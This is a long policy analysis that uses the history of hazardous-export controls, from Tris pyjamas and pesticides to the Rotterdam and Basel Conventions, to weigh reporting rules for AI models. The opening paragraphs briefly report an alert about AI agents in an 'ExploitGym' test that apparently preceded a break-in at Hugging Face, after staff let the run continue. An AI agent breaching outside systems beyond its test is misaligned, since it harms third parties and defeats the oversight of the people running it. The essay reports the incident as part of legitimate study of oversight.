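Before the general release in June, the regulator would have received one quarterly summary, no annual review and either one release-time report or none. The quarterly schedule has the best timing, but partly by luck. If filing dates fell at random, a quarterly summary would have arrived within the 42 days before partner access about 46% of the time (42 ÷ 91), and an annual review about 12% of the time (42 ÷ 365). At 29 points of progress a year, a delay of 310 days amounts to about 25 points, five times the average lead of internal models over public ones.

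The earliest report would also have contained the least detail. A summary on 31 March could have included what Anthropic had learned since its 24-hour review, but a summary of risk assessments does not have to list individual incidents. The release-time report is more useful for learning about incidents because the system card for Mythos Preview described them.

The periodic reports are the only ones that apply to a model that a company never releases, such as OpenAI's research model. A quarterly summary on 30 June would have come three days after the alert about agents in the ExploitGym test and 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Even if OpenAI had counted the test as internal use, the summary would probably not have mentioned the alert, because the staff who handled it had decided they did not need to stop the run.

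## The historical record: hazardous exports and the rise of prior informed consent

Governments have argued since the 1970s about whether a country may export what it forbids at home. The early disputes concerned pesticides, medicines and children's clothes. They led to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Rotterdam Convention on chemicals, which both require an importing country's consent.

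The American part of this history is well documented because Congress investigated it. A subcommittee held three days of hearings in July 1978, and the hearing record (House Committee on Government Operations, 1978) contains trade figures, a survey of the statutes and arguments from both sides.

### Pyjamas, pesticides and seed grain

Manufacturers used the flame retardant Tris in children's sleepwear. In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the sale of children's clothing containing it, after a National Cancer Institute study found that it caused cancer in laboratory animals (CPSC, 1977). The ban left pyjama makers with millions of dollars' worth of stock they couldn't sell. They sued, and the ban was overturned in June, according to the documentary maker Retro Report. In August an appeals court let the Commission enforce a ban against one company at a time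 (later notice, CPSC, 1977).

Some companies sold their stock abroad. The CPSC assured the subcommittee that these companies were exporting few of the garments, if any, but the subcommittee later learned of exports worth at least $5 million. The CPSC thought it had no power to stop the exports and turned to the Commerce Department. Commerce replied that it could act only if the State Department found that the exports significantly affected American foreign policy, and the State Department found that they did not.

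On 14 June 1978, 14 months after the domestic ban, the CPSC banned the exports after all. It reasoned that the law exempted only goods made for export, and manufacturers had made these pyjamas for American shops. The ban still mattered because companies held large stocks. When the CPSC ordered companies to report them that month, 76 reported a total of about nine million garments, according to a letter in the Reagan Library.

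Pesticides were a much bigger trade. Jacob Scherr, a lawyer for the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, testified that the United States exported 588 million pounds of pesticides in 1975. About 15% of that, or 88 million pounds, consisted of products that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never registered for American use, or whose registration it had cancelled or suspended. *A Policy Aground* (Brownstein, 1980) reports that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, put exports of such products in 1976 at 161 million pounds, or 30% of pesticide exports.

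The true share of unregistered pesticides is unlikely to have doubled in a year. Records were poor because products made only for export were largely exempt from reporting and the Commerce Department's trade figures grouped many pesticides together. GAO put the share at about a quarter in an undated estimate.

These totals include both pesticides whose registration had been cancelled or suspended and pesticides that had never been registered. The subcommittee counted just over 6 million pounds of cancelled or suspended pesticides among the 1976 exports. If GAO's total is also right, about 96% of the exported pesticides that were illegal to use in the United States had never been registered there. A company might leave a pesticide unregistered because it is dangerous, or because it kills a pest that American farmers don't have. The EPA did not know the ingredients of some of these products.

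The EPA never registered the pesticide leptophos, but in 1975 its manufacturer, Velsicol, exported about 3.1 million pounds of it to 30 countries. More than half went to Egypt, which had no procedures for regulating pesticides. Scherr cited a newspaper report that leptophos had killed a number of Egyptian farmers and more than 1,000 water buffalo. Making pesticides for export also harmed people in the United States. Workers at the Texas factory that made leptophos became ill, some with partial paralysis. Another pesticide, Kepone, was made almost entirely for export, with 99% of American production in 1974 and 1975 sold to foreign buyers. One Virginia manufacturer stopped making it after 70 people connected with the plant became seriously ill, including 10 wives and children of employees.

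Some leptophos returned to the United States as residue on Mexican tomatoes, beans and other vegetables. Journalists called this kind of return the "circle of poison". GAO's *Better Regulation of Pesticide Exports and Pesticide Residues in Imported Food* (1979) found that, over 15 months, half the imported food that inspectors judged adulterated still went on sale.

It is less clear that exported pesticides caused much of this contamination. GAO's *Pesticides* (1993) found few cases in which unregistered American exports had left illegal residues on imported food. Testing was limited, partly because inspectors lacked timely information about which pesticides companies were exporting. The finding is a reason to doubt that the trade was poisoning American shoppers on a large scale, but it does not measure the risk to farmworkers abroad, who handled the pesticides directly.

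The deadliest case in the hearing record happened in Iraq in 1971 and 1972. Iraq had imported thousands of tons of wheat and barley coated with a mercury fungicide that the United States and other developed countries had banned. The grain was meant for planting, but people ate it. Scherr's written statement reports more than 400 deaths and up to 5,000 hospital admissions. These figures are approximate, since Scherr took them from a 1976 book.

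The statement does not identify who sold the grain, so it is weak evidence about American exports. A warning from one government to another might not have prevented the deaths unless Iraqi officials had passed it on to the families who received the grain.

### What American law allowed

Esther Peterson, President Jimmy Carter's adviser on consumer affairs, gave the subcommittee charts of the relevant laws. The main export rules in mid-1978 were these:

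| Product | Export rule |
|---|---|
| Consumer products that broke a safety standard or ban | Allowed if made or sold for export, kept off the American market and labelled for export |
| Clothing and fabrics that failed flammability standards | Allowed if labelled for export |
| Pesticides | Allowed if intended solely for export and packed to the foreign buyer's specifications |
| Industrial chemicals | Allowed, with notice to the foreign government if the EPA had restricted the chemical. The EPA could stop exports that endangered health or the environment in the United States |
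| Banned medical devices | Allowed only if the health secretary found no conflict with public health and the importing country approved |
| New drugs without American approval | Prohibited, except for research at the foreign government's formal request |

Most of these rules depended on whether a product was for the American market. Under the law on industrial chemicals, danger only to foreigners was not grounds for stopping an export. The rule for medical devices was a form of prior informed consent in American law well before the treaties.

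Announcing a ban in advance could also encourage exports. On 30 June 1977, the CPSC proposed a ban, effective the following February, on baby pacifiers that had choked infants to death. After the proposal, companies exported more than 500,000 of them.

Later in 1978, Congress added export notice requirements to several of these laws. A company exporting consumer products that broke an American standard or ban had to tell the CPSC, normally 30 days ahead, and the CPSC told the foreign government. The foreign buyer of an unregistered pesticide had to sign a statement acknowledging that it was unregistered, and a copy went to the buyer's government. These notices did not give the foreign government a veto. Scherr had wanted an environmental official from the importing country's government, rather than a buyer who had already decided to buy, to certify that the country had weighed the risks.

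The EPA was slow to make even simple notices work. A 1972 amendment required it to tell other governments when it cancelled or suspended a pesticide's registration, but it published no procedures until 1975, and in 1979 GAO found that it had not sent these notices. GAO's *Pesticides*, a 1989 review, covered 16 companies that exported about 80% of unregistered pesticide products and found that the EPA had received export notices for only about 26% of the products. This was partly because the EPA's own policy exempted unregistered pesticides that were similar to registered ones. The notices it did receive were often too unclear for foreign governments to identify the product. GAO later reported that the EPA had expanded the information required in export notices in February 1993, more than 14 years after Congress created them.

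The CPSC treated goods more strictly if they had already been on sale in the United States. In May 1984, it voted 3–1 to keep its ban on exporting such goods if they broke its rules under two of the main product-safety laws. A company could therefore export an unsafe rattle made for foreign customers, but not an identical one that had been on sale in an American shop.

The opinions in CPSC (1984) show that the policy was largely about protecting Americans. Commissioner Stuart Statler argued that if companies could sell their unsafe products abroad, they would have less reason to make safe ones for the home market. He mentioned a Connecticut dealer who still wanted to export Tris-treated pyjama fabric seven years after the domestic ban.

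Terrence Scanlon, who dissented, asked whether the commissioners were supposed to be "international nannies". He thought Congress had left the decision to the importing country once it received notice. He also doubted Statler's economic argument, since the cost of a recall and the loss of the American market already gave companies a much stronger reason to comply.

### An executive order that lasted 33 days

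The Carter administration set up a working group on hazardous exports in May 1978. Peterson expected its recommendations that September, but the group was still working on its fifth draft in August 1980. According to Brownstein, the draft would have kept the existing notice laws and added an annual summary of American bans and restrictions. Its main new proposal was to require export licences for a few extremely hazardous products.

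The procedure was cumbersome. Before a product went on the licensing list, it had to pass reviews by the agency that regulated it, an interagency group, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The two departments would then consider each licence application separately. The plan did not cover hazardous waste, factories that moved abroad or pesticides that no company had submitted for American registration. Based on the 1976 figures, the last exclusion could have left out most of the pesticide trade in question.

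Business groups objected strongly. The chemical company DuPont argued that the plan would worsen the trade deficit and push American companies to produce abroad. The United Steelworkers thought the plan too weak. The union wanted strict export controls on all banned and significantly restricted substances, and it wanted the government to warn other countries when a hazardous industry was moving there.

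On 15 January 1981, five days before he left office, Carter signed Executive Order 12264 on the export of "banned or significantly restricted substances". Ronald Reagan revoked it on 17 February. *Executive Order 12290* (Reagan, 1981) gave only one reason, which was to administer the export law with "the minimum regulatory burden".

Representative Michael Barnes had warned that an executive order would be less durable than a statute. His own bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required licences for dangerous exports and allowed the government to grant them only if the importing country knew about the American restrictions and still wanted the product. The 1978 notices were weaker than Carter's licences, but statutes required them, so a new president could not revoke them alone. Around 1990 both houses of Congress passed legislation to restrict pesticide exports, but they never agreed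 on a final version.

### Different needs and unequal information

The best argument for allowing these exports is that the same product can be a bad choice in one country and a good one in another. American regulators had refused to approve the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera, partly because it caused breast tumours in dogs. Several developing countries wanted it for family planning. Representative Garry Brown pointed out that its benefits would be greater where childbirth was more dangerous.

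Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contraceptive kills 20 of every 100,000 women who use it, and that every user would otherwise have had a child. For every 100,000 users, the drug would cause 10 extra deaths in a country where childbirth kills 10 mothers in 100,000, but prevent a net 480 deaths in a country where childbirth kills 500. Regulators in the two countries could agree about the drug's risks and still make opposite decisions.

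Peterson gave a similar example. American regulators limited the antibiotic chloramphenicol, sold as Chloromycetin, to a few serious diseases, but doctors elsewhere used it against dangerous infections that were rare in the United States. Yet Scherr cited testimony that companies also promoted it in Latin America for tonsillitis and even the common cold, although it could cause a fatal blood disease.

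Others doubted that importing countries could make an informed choice. Peterson acknowledged that many of them could not evaluate or test the products. Scherr said their officials often relied on pesticide salesmen for information, and the ministries in charge of imports might have little contact with the health ministry. Representative Robert Drinan thought many importing countries had no official qualified to judge a new drug.

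A more basic objection to relying on notices came from a lawyer for the San Francisco firm Public Advocates, who argued that the United States had banned these products because it thought warnings would not protect its own citizens, so a warning should not be enough for foreigners either. A notice to a government differs from a warning label because the government can respond by banning the product. This answers the objection only if the government has the staff to evaluate the notice and enforce a ban.

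In 1977 Kenya's water minister, J. C. Kiano, told the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that developing countries would no longer tolerate being "dumping grounds" for inadequately tested products. The 58-member council urged governments to require the "knowledge and consent" of the importing country's authorities before allowing exports of harmful chemicals that were unacceptable at home. At the council's 1978 meeting, Bangladesh, Ghana, Iran, Jamaica, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines joined Kenya in expressing concern.

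This weakens the claim that respect for sovereignty required the United States to leave the trade alone. The importing countries wanted to decide for themselves, which required information and a way to enforce a refusal.

### From voluntary codes to binding treaties

An American rule could not control the trade alone, because a buyer could turn to a supplier in another country. The first international rules were voluntary. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and UNEP followed in 1987 with the London Guidelines on exchanging information about chemicals in trade. In 1989 the two organisations added a joint procedure for prior informed consent. FAO and UNEP's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2005) says the procedure helped governments get the information they needed. But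 a country could still let its companies ignore an importing country's refusal without breaking any treaty.

Governments at the 1992 Rio summit called for a binding agreement on prior informed consent by 2000. Negotiators finished the text in March 1998, governments adopted it in Rotterdam that September, and it took effect on 24 February 2004, after 50 ratifications. This was nearly 27 years after UNEP's council first called for exports to require the importing country's knowledge and consent. The earlier voluntary procedure was still useful, because the treaty could take over its chemicals and countries did not have to resubmit their answers.

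The rules on waste became binding much sooner. Governments agreed on the Basel Convention in March 1989, and it took effect on 5 May 1992, according to the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989). One likely reason is that farmers want pesticides, while few people want another country's toxic waste.

### The Rotterdam Convention: one answer for each chemical

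The Rotterdam Convention covers pesticides and industrial chemicals. The main procedure has five steps:

1. A member country that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment notifies the treaty's secretariat within 90 days.
2. Once the secretariat has valid notifications from two regions of the world, a committee of government experts reviews the chemical. A developing country can also propose a pesticide on its own if the product is causing severe harm under local conditions.
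3. The member countries decide whether to list the chemical. They need consensus, so a single country can block a listing, and a few have done so for chrysotile asbestos.
4. The secretariat sends every member a guidance document on the chemical. Each has nine months to consent to imports, refuse them, consent with conditions or give an interim response.
5. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months. Exporting countries then have up to six months to make their companies comply.

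A country that refuses imports of a chemical must refuse them from every source and stop producing the chemical for its own market. This prevents governments from using the treaty to protect a local manufacturer. A country also cannot refuse a pesticide from a supplier it distrusts while buying it from another.

If a country does not answer, exports to it should stop, but only for one year and with wide exceptions. A company may still export the chemical if the importing country has registered it, has used or imported it before without banning it, or has an authority that explicitly consents at the company's request. The exception for past use matters a great deal for older pesticides, which a country may have used for years without assessing them.

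The protection also starts late, and a government that lacks the staff to answer could wait 21 months for it. If the secretariat sends out a guidance document on 1 January 2027, answers are due by 1 October. The secretariat reports a missed deadline in its next six-monthly circular, which might not appear until April 2028. The restriction begins six months after that, in October 2028, and lasts one year.

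The treaty has a weaker rule for chemicals that are not on the list. A country that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must notify the importing country before the first export after the ban, and then before the first export in each calendar year. If the importing country does not acknowledge the first notice within 30 days, the exporter's government must send another, as FAO explains. The shipment does not need the importing country's consent. The rule is much like the American notices of 1978, but it applies to every member of the treaty.

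The treaty would not have covered all the earlier cases. Tris and mercury compounds are now on the list, but the treaty defines a chemical as a substance on its own or in a mixture or preparation. That probably excludes finished pyjamas, and seed grain coated with fungicide would be a difficult case. Egypt could have proposed listing leptophos, but only after the pesticide had started causing harm. The treaty also would not have bound the United States, which exported the leptophos and the pyjamas, because it has not joined.

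### The Basel Convention: consent for each shipment

The Basel Convention requires consent to particular shipments of waste. The current United Nations text sets out this procedure:

1. The treaty's annexes list categories of waste and hazardous properties. Any member can add to these for its own trade by defining other wastes as hazardous in its national law.
2. A member may prohibit imports of hazardous waste altogether. Once it has told the other members, they must not allow exports to it.
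3. If there is no prohibition, the exporting country must notify the importing country of the planned shipment, along with any country the waste will pass through, or make the company do so.
4. The importing country replies in writing. It can consent, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
5. The exporting country may let the shipment leave only after confirmation that the importing country has consented and that a contract requires the disposal company to manage the waste safely.

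If the importing country does not reply, the shipment cannot leave. An overworked ministry is therefore protected by default, whereas under the Rotterdam Convention it may have to act to get any protection. Countries on the route normally have to consent too, but they can waive this requirement. If a country has waived it and does not respond within 60 days, the shipment may go ahead.

Even when the importing country has consented, the exporting country must block a shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed safely. It cannot pass this responsibility to the importing country. This partly answers the concern about weak regulators, because consent from an official who cannot inspect the disposal site is not enough.

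The exporting country also has duties after the waste leaves. A document travels with the shipment, and the disposal company must report when it receives the waste and when it finishes disposing of it. If the contract cannot be completed and there is no safe alternative, the exporting country must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back, normally within 90 days. If the shipment was illegal because of the exporter or the producer of the waste, the limit is normally 30 days.

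An amendment to the Basel Convention that took effect in December 2019 goes beyond requiring consent. It prohibits a group of mostly rich countries from sending hazardous waste to countries outside the group, including for recycling. A poorer country's government can no longer accept such waste from the countries bound by the amendment, even if the country has a good recycling plant and wants the business. The convention's members decided that the risk of uninformed or pressured consent outweighed that loss of choice. For chemicals, the Rotterdam Convention still leaves the choice to the importing country.

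### How the two kinds of consent compare

Importing countries can have many more decisions to make under the Basel Convention than under the Rotterdam Convention. If five companies each sent one shipment a month to each of ten countries, they would send 600 shipments a year. For a chemical listed under the Rotterdam Convention, one standing answer from each country would cover all its shipments until it changed its mind, so ten answers would be enough. The same number of hazardous waste shipments under the Basel Convention might require 600 decisions.

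The Basel Convention lets countries reduce this burden by using one notice for up to 12 months of similar waste going to the same disposal company through the same customs offices. If every route in the example qualified, the total would fall to 50 decisions a year. That is still five times as many as under the Rotterdam Convention, and the decisions would need to be renewed each year.

The extra work gives the importing country more control. An official who reviews a waste shipment knows who is sending it, who will receive it and what the contract requires. A standing answer applies to a chemical regardless of who buys it, so a plantation with trained staff and a village shop with no safety equipment may get it on the same terms, unless the country has set conditions and can enforce them. The answer can also become outdated if nobody reviews it. But for a product with thousands of ordinary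 buyers, checking every shipment could overwhelm a small ministry, and officials might start approving notices without reading them.

Both treaties make the exporting country responsible for stopping a forbidden shipment. This is sensible because the company's staff and assets are usually there, and the importing country may not have enough customs inspectors. But it also means that enforcing an importing country's refusal depends on a foreign government's willingness to act against its own exporters. Basel members agree to treat illegal waste shipments as criminal, but each country sets its own penalties. The Rotterdam Convention left its members to agree later on a procedure for dealing with members that broke the rules.

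## Trade and compliance data: how well consent rules have worked

World trade in waste grew from 45 million tons in 1992, the year the Basel Convention took effect, to 221 million in 2008, according to *Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013). The treaty may still have slowed this growth, because trade of every kind was growing rapidly. To judge a consent rule, researchers have to estimate what countries would have traded if they had never joined.

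### Waste shipments before and after ratification

The two economists tested both the Basel Convention and its later Ban Amendment, which bars shipments from mostly rich countries to the rest of the world. They used customs statistics for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008, adding up trade under 60 codes for products described as waste, scrap, slag, residue or ash. They could not rely on the figures that members report under the treaty, because a country starts reporting only once it joins.

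Simple comparisons of these figures can mislead in either direction. Average shipments from rich to poorer countries stayed fairly flat when both had joined the convention, and grew fivefold when one or both had not. But the biggest traders joined first. Countries that joined in 1992 exported an average of 1.5 million tons a year over the whole period, against 390,000 tons for those that joined in 2000, so late joiners lowered the average for members even if no country changed its behaviour. After poorer countries ratified the Ban Amendment, their average shipment from a rich country more than tripled, to 136,000 tons. The general boom probably explains much of that rise, and countries that were already receiving a lot of waste may also have been keener to sign.

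Comparing changes removes part of the problem. After a rich country ratified the Ban Amendment, its average shipment to another rich country grew by 17,051 tons. If the ban had worked, shipments to poorer countries should have grown by less, or fallen. They grew by 17,290 tons, 239 tons more.

The full analysis uses a gravity model, the standard tool for studying trade, which gets its name because trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. In simplified form, the most demanding version is:

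ln(waste shipped) = exporter-year effect + importer-year effect + country-pair effect + *β* × ban + error

The exporter-year effect absorbs anything that changed all of a country's exports in a given year, such as a recession or a new recycling law, and the importer-year effect does the same for imports. The country-pair effect absorbs lasting ties, such as a shared border. *β* then measures how much trade on a route changed after ratification, compared with the same countries' other routes. Because the model uses logarithms, the percentage change is e^*β* − 1.

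Without most of these controls, ratification by the exporter was associated with a 33% fall in shipments from rich to poorer countries. With all of them, the fall was about 15% (*β* = −0.167), which Kellenberg and Levinson could not distinguish from no change. They also looked for signs that waste was being rerouted through rich countries that hadn't ratified, and found none.

They did find one effect in a narrower set of 20 codes that consist almost entirely of hazardous waste, where shipments from rich countries were 44% lower after a poorer importer ratified. Ratification by the exporter still made no detectable difference. They doubt that the drop reflects international cooperation, because a country can restrict its own imports without an amendment.

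Their data have two important weaknesses. The first is that customs codes classify waste by product rather than by the hazards the treaty defines. A crushed car is coded as scrap metal whether or not its oil and antifreeze were drained, but it is hazardous only if they weren't. The 60-code measure correlated at only 0.51 with members' official reports of hazardous waste, and the narrower measure at 0.37. If the ban cut the dangerous part of the trade while harmless scrap kept growing, the study could have missed the effect. The second weakness is that the data stop 11 years before the Ban Amendment took legal effect, although most countries that had ratified it by then had already put it into national law. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), 104 of Basel's 191 members have now joined the amendment.

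The amount of waste shipped is a poor measure of the convention's own success. Members generally may not trade waste with non-members, so a route that closed when one country joined can reopen when the other does. In the narrower data, trade was almost 50% higher once both countries were members. Some of that may be waste that the importing country knowingly accepted, as the treaty intends.

### Chemicals under a consent rule and under a ban

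*Are International Environmental Policies Effective?* (Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2018) applied a similar model to the Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions. Stockholm, which took effect in 2004, requires members to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. Because Rotterdam requires consent and Stockholm mostly imposes bans, the study also offers a rough comparison of the two approaches.

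The authors followed each chemical separately between each pair of 88 countries from 1995 to 2012. A total can hide a fall in one chemical behind a rise in another, and following them separately avoids that. The main estimates from both studies are:

| Treaty and goods | Who ratified | Change in trade from rich to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Ban Amendment, 60 waste codes | Exporter | 15% fall, not distinguishable from zero |
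| Basel Ban Amendment, 20 hazardous codes | Importer | 44% fall |
| Rotterdam Convention | Exporter | 7% fall |
| Rotterdam Convention | Importer | No detectable change |
| Stockholm Convention | Exporter | 8% fall, not distinguishable from zero |
| Stockholm Convention | Importer | 15% fall |

Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso give the last figure as around 16%, but their formula produces 14.5%. The estimates are too uncertain to support their conclusion that bans may work better than consent. The Rotterdam estimate is −0.073 with a standard error of 0.036, and the Stockholm estimate is −0.157 with a standard error of 0.080. If the two are independent, the difference of 0.084 has a standard error of about 0.087, so chance could easily account for it. Each estimate alone is compatible with an effect close to zero, or with one nearly twice as large as the table shows.

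The Rotterdam result fits a treaty that relies on exporting countries to stop forbidden shipments. The estimated fall grew from 10% in 2004 to 38% by 2011. The effect was clear for African importers but not for Asian ones.

The main reason for caution about the treaty's effect is timing. In a test using false ratification dates, trade in chemicals covered by the Rotterdam Convention appeared to start falling three years before countries actually ratified. The paper suggests that companies and governments were preparing for the treaty. The same pattern would appear if countries ratified because they were already giving up these chemicals, in which case the treaty deserves less credit. The main sample also includes only trade that continued every year, so it leaves out any route that closed completely, which would be the treaty's clearest success.

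### Shipments to countries that had refused

A more direct test of a consent rule is whether trade stops when the importing country refuses consent. *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties* (Selin, 2023) describes an analysis by Zou and colleagues of more than 66,000 trade records for 46 chemicals on the Rotterdam Convention's list. From 2004 to 2019, 40% of the trade by volume went from one member to another that had refused consent.

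Scimex's *Huge volumes of hazardous chemicals are being traded illegally* puts the illegal trade at 25.7 million tonnes out of 64.5 million. *Global regulations disregarded*, a statement from Empa, the Swiss research institute that initiated the study, gives 27.5 million, but only the lower figure matches the 40% share.

Most of the refused trade was in ethylene dichloride, a raw material for PVC plastic. Ethylene dichloride made up 55.3 million tonnes of the total trade, and all the other chemicals together made up 9.2 million. Even if every tonne of the other chemicals had gone to a country that refused it, at least 16.5 million of the 25.7 million tonnes of refused trade must have been ethylene dichloride.

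This matters because the treaty lists ethylene dichloride as a pesticide, and a country's answer applies to that use. Customs statistics don't record what a buyer will do with a chemical, so a delivery to a plastics factory in a country that had refused the pesticide could look illegal without breaking the treaty. The 40% figure is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that exporters ignore 40% of refusals for pesticides.

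The statistics have other flaws. When the exporter's and importer's figures differed, the researchers used the higher one, which may overstate the trade. Smuggled and mislabelled goods don't appear. More encouragingly, Selin also reports that trade fell for over 70% of the highly hazardous chemicals in the study, though private farming standards and other influences may have contributed to the decline.

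Some of the remaining trade is hard to excuse. Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso counted 120 national answers on the pesticide aldrin, and 113 were refusals. According to Empa, countries were still trading aldrin long after the Stockholm Convention had banned it. Empa's explanation is that in many countries the environment ministry is responsible for the Rotterdam Convention, but the customs authority supervises trade.

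### Missing answers and mild penalties

The Rotterdam procedure calls for only 56 standing answers from each country, by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count, but some governments had never sent any by November 2022. That month, the treaty's compliance committee asked the secretariat to write to them and find out why (Rotterdam Convention, *Exports and imports of chemicals listed in Annex III*, 2024). Bolivia still had answers outstanding in May 2025, when it held a national workshop to help complete them (BRS Conventions, 2025).

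Evidence on exporters' notices comes largely from questionnaires that governments complete about themselves. Between October 2023 and July 2024, the Rotterdam Convention secretariat collected answers covering 2022, which it published in March 2025. If a country stopped sending notices in January 2022, other members might not have seen its answers until more than three years later. The system for reporting illegal trade is weaker still because, according to the BRS Conventions website, reporting confirmed cases to the secretariat is voluntary.

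Members of the Rotterdam Convention agreed on a compliance procedure 15 years after the treaty took effect, and the compliance committee first met in 2022. It can advise a country and arrange help. In more serious cases it can recommend that the members issue a statement of concern or make the breach public. It cannot fine anyone or suspend trade. In 2025 the members responded to its work mainly by planning more training, including on how exporting countries can make their companies respect import refusals. The Basel Convention's equivalent committee received a mandate that year to adopt stronger measures against countries that persistently break the rules, according to the Council of the EU (2025).

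Even mild pressure seems to have had some effect. IISD's *CRC 20 Conducts Reviews Amid Questions About Convention's Effectiveness* reports that a member of the treaty's expert committee described a "landslide" of notices about national bans, which many people credited to the new compliance procedure.

The number of notices rose, but when the experts reviewed 35 in September 2025, covering 18 pesticides, they found that many did not meet the treaty's criteria. Often the government had not based its ban on an assessment of risks under local conditions (IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*). Some had used other methods that their own laws allowed. A ban can therefore be reasonable and protect people at home without helping to add the chemical to the international list.

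### How a few countries block a listing

Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, met the criteria for listing. Listing requires consensus, which they have still not reached. At the 2025 conference, six of the 167 members opposed listing it.

Chrysotile is one of several such cases. The 2025 conference considered ten proposals and accepted two, for the pesticide carbosulfan and for concentrated formulations of the pesticide fenthion. The 2023 conference listed one chemical out of seven. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names only Russia as opposing the listing of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the Stockholm Convention's members agreed to eliminate, with exemptions, at the 2025 joint meetings.

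Opponents of listing a chemical have reasons beyond protecting manufacturers. In the long dispute over the weedkiller paraquat, governments cited a lack of alternatives, the possible cost of replacing it and harm to trade, according to *Paraquat at 63*. Some developing countries also object that private certification schemes use the treaty's list to decide which pesticides farmers may use. A listing that legally requires only consent could then shut a farmer out of a foreign market. Observers at the 2025 conference replied that the major schemes already treat the disputed chemicals as hazardous, which weakens the argument for blocking their listing.

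After the 2006 refusal, the campaigner Carl Smith said, "Listing isn't a ban" (quoted in Renner 2007, in *Policy*). He was right about the law, but the dispute over certification shows why governments may oppose a listing as if it were a ban.

In 2023 some members tried to get round the veto by proposing a separate list of blocked chemicals. The consent procedure would have applied to countries that ratified the list. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the conference drop an item from its agenda after three unsuccessful meetings. This would have helped the blocking countries, but Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

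### The EU's stricter consent rule

Regulation (EU) No 649/2012 lets the EU require export notices without waiting for consensus under the Rotterdam Convention. It has its own, much longer list of chemicals that the EU has banned or severely restricted. A company must notify its national authority at least 35 days before its first export of a listed chemical each year. The authority passes the notice to the European Chemicals Agency, which sends it to the importing country, even if that country has not joined the Convention.

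The regulation also requires explicit consent for many chemicals that are not on the treaty's list, for which the treaty requires only notice. Whether consent is needed depends on how broadly the EU has restricted the chemical. For example, notice may be enough if the EU has banned a substance on farms but still allows it in disinfectants. If an importing country does not reply within 60 days, the exporter's government can sometimes allow the shipment, for example when official evidence shows that the importing country has registered the chemical.

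These notices are the best public record of the trade. The investigative outlet Unearthed and the Swiss organisation Public Eye used freedom of information requests to collect the notices for pesticides that the EU had banned on its own farms. Companies planned to export about 81,600 tonnes of these pesticides in 2018 (Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises*, 2025) and almost 122,000 tonnes in 2024, about 50% more (Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*). Estimates of the share going to low- and middle-income countries range from over half (foodwatch, 2025) to three-quarters (Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides*, 2025).

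The totals are estimates that companies make before the year's first shipment. The companies may then export more, less or nothing, as Unearthed's *Interactive map* (2025) explains. Most figures also give the weight of the whole mixture, so they overstate the amount of the banned chemical.

Part of the increase may come from stricter EU rules rather than larger exports. The notices covered 75 banned chemicals in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2018. If a company exported 1,000 tonnes of a pesticide every year and the EU banned it in 2020, the count would rise by 1,000 tonnes although the company's exports had not changed. The total is still a fair measure of the export double standard, because each new ban widens it unless the exports stop too.

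Official reviews are slow to appear. The European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025), which covers how the regulation worked from 2020 to 2022, reached EU governments at the end of September 2025.

### Export bans and where production goes

In 2020 the European Commission promised to end the production of banned chemicals for export, and it planned to propose a law by the end of 2023. In October 2025 a written question in the European Parliament still asked which legal tool the Commission would use (European Parliament's *Exports of chemicals banned in the EU* (2025)).

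France had already acted alone by passing a law in October 2018. From January 2022, the law banned the production, storage and circulation of pesticides containing substances the EU had rejected on health or environmental grounds. Manufacturers challenged it before the Constitutional Council, arguing that the ban would protect nobody because foreign farmers would buy the same products from competitors.

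The Council upheld the law on 31 January 2020. It accepted that other countries might continue to allow these pesticides, but held that legislators could stop companies in France from contributing to harm abroad. It also noted that the law gave companies just over three years to adapt. The ruling settled whether France may impose such a ban, but not whether the manufacturers' practical prediction was correct.

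The law has loopholes. It covers only finished pesticides, so a company can still export the active substance on its own for someone else to mix. It also depends on why a substance lost its EU approval, and a manufacturer that lets an approval lapse may avoid a formal finding of danger. Belgium has since adopted its own export ban. Switzerland took a narrower approach in 2021, prohibiting exports of five pesticides, including paraquat, and requiring the importing country's consent for others banned in Switzerland.

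The EU total shows that France's law did not end the European trade, but it doesn't show whether French production stopped or moved. A company with factories in several member states could supply the same customers from outside France. The Swiss ban is limited in a similar way, because Syngenta, the Swiss company best known for paraquat, has long manufactured it in northern England, where Swiss export law doesn't apply.

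Brexit shows how easily a trade can drop out of one jurisdiction's figures. Public Eye calculates that EU exports, excluding the United Kingdom's, more than doubled between 2018 and 2024. The remaining members must therefore have notified less than 61,000 tonnes in 2018, and Britain more than 20,000. The EU stopped counting British exports when Britain left, whether or not any factories closed.

### Applying the enforceability test

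The short list of substances made these rules workable. An exporter can look up whether the law covers a chemical, and an authority does not have to prove each time that it is dangerous. The EU's system also requires exporters to identify themselves before they ship. But the Rotterdam Convention's procedure for adding chemicals lets a few governments keep one off the list for decades.

Customs checks provided an observable event and, unusually, a way for outsiders to check what governments report. The exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so researchers can compare their figures. They could not do this for model weights sent as a file. Customs records are much less useful when legality depends on the buyer's purpose, as with ethylene dichloride, or on whether someone drained a scrapped car. They also help only if customs officers know which shipments the environment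 ministry has refused.

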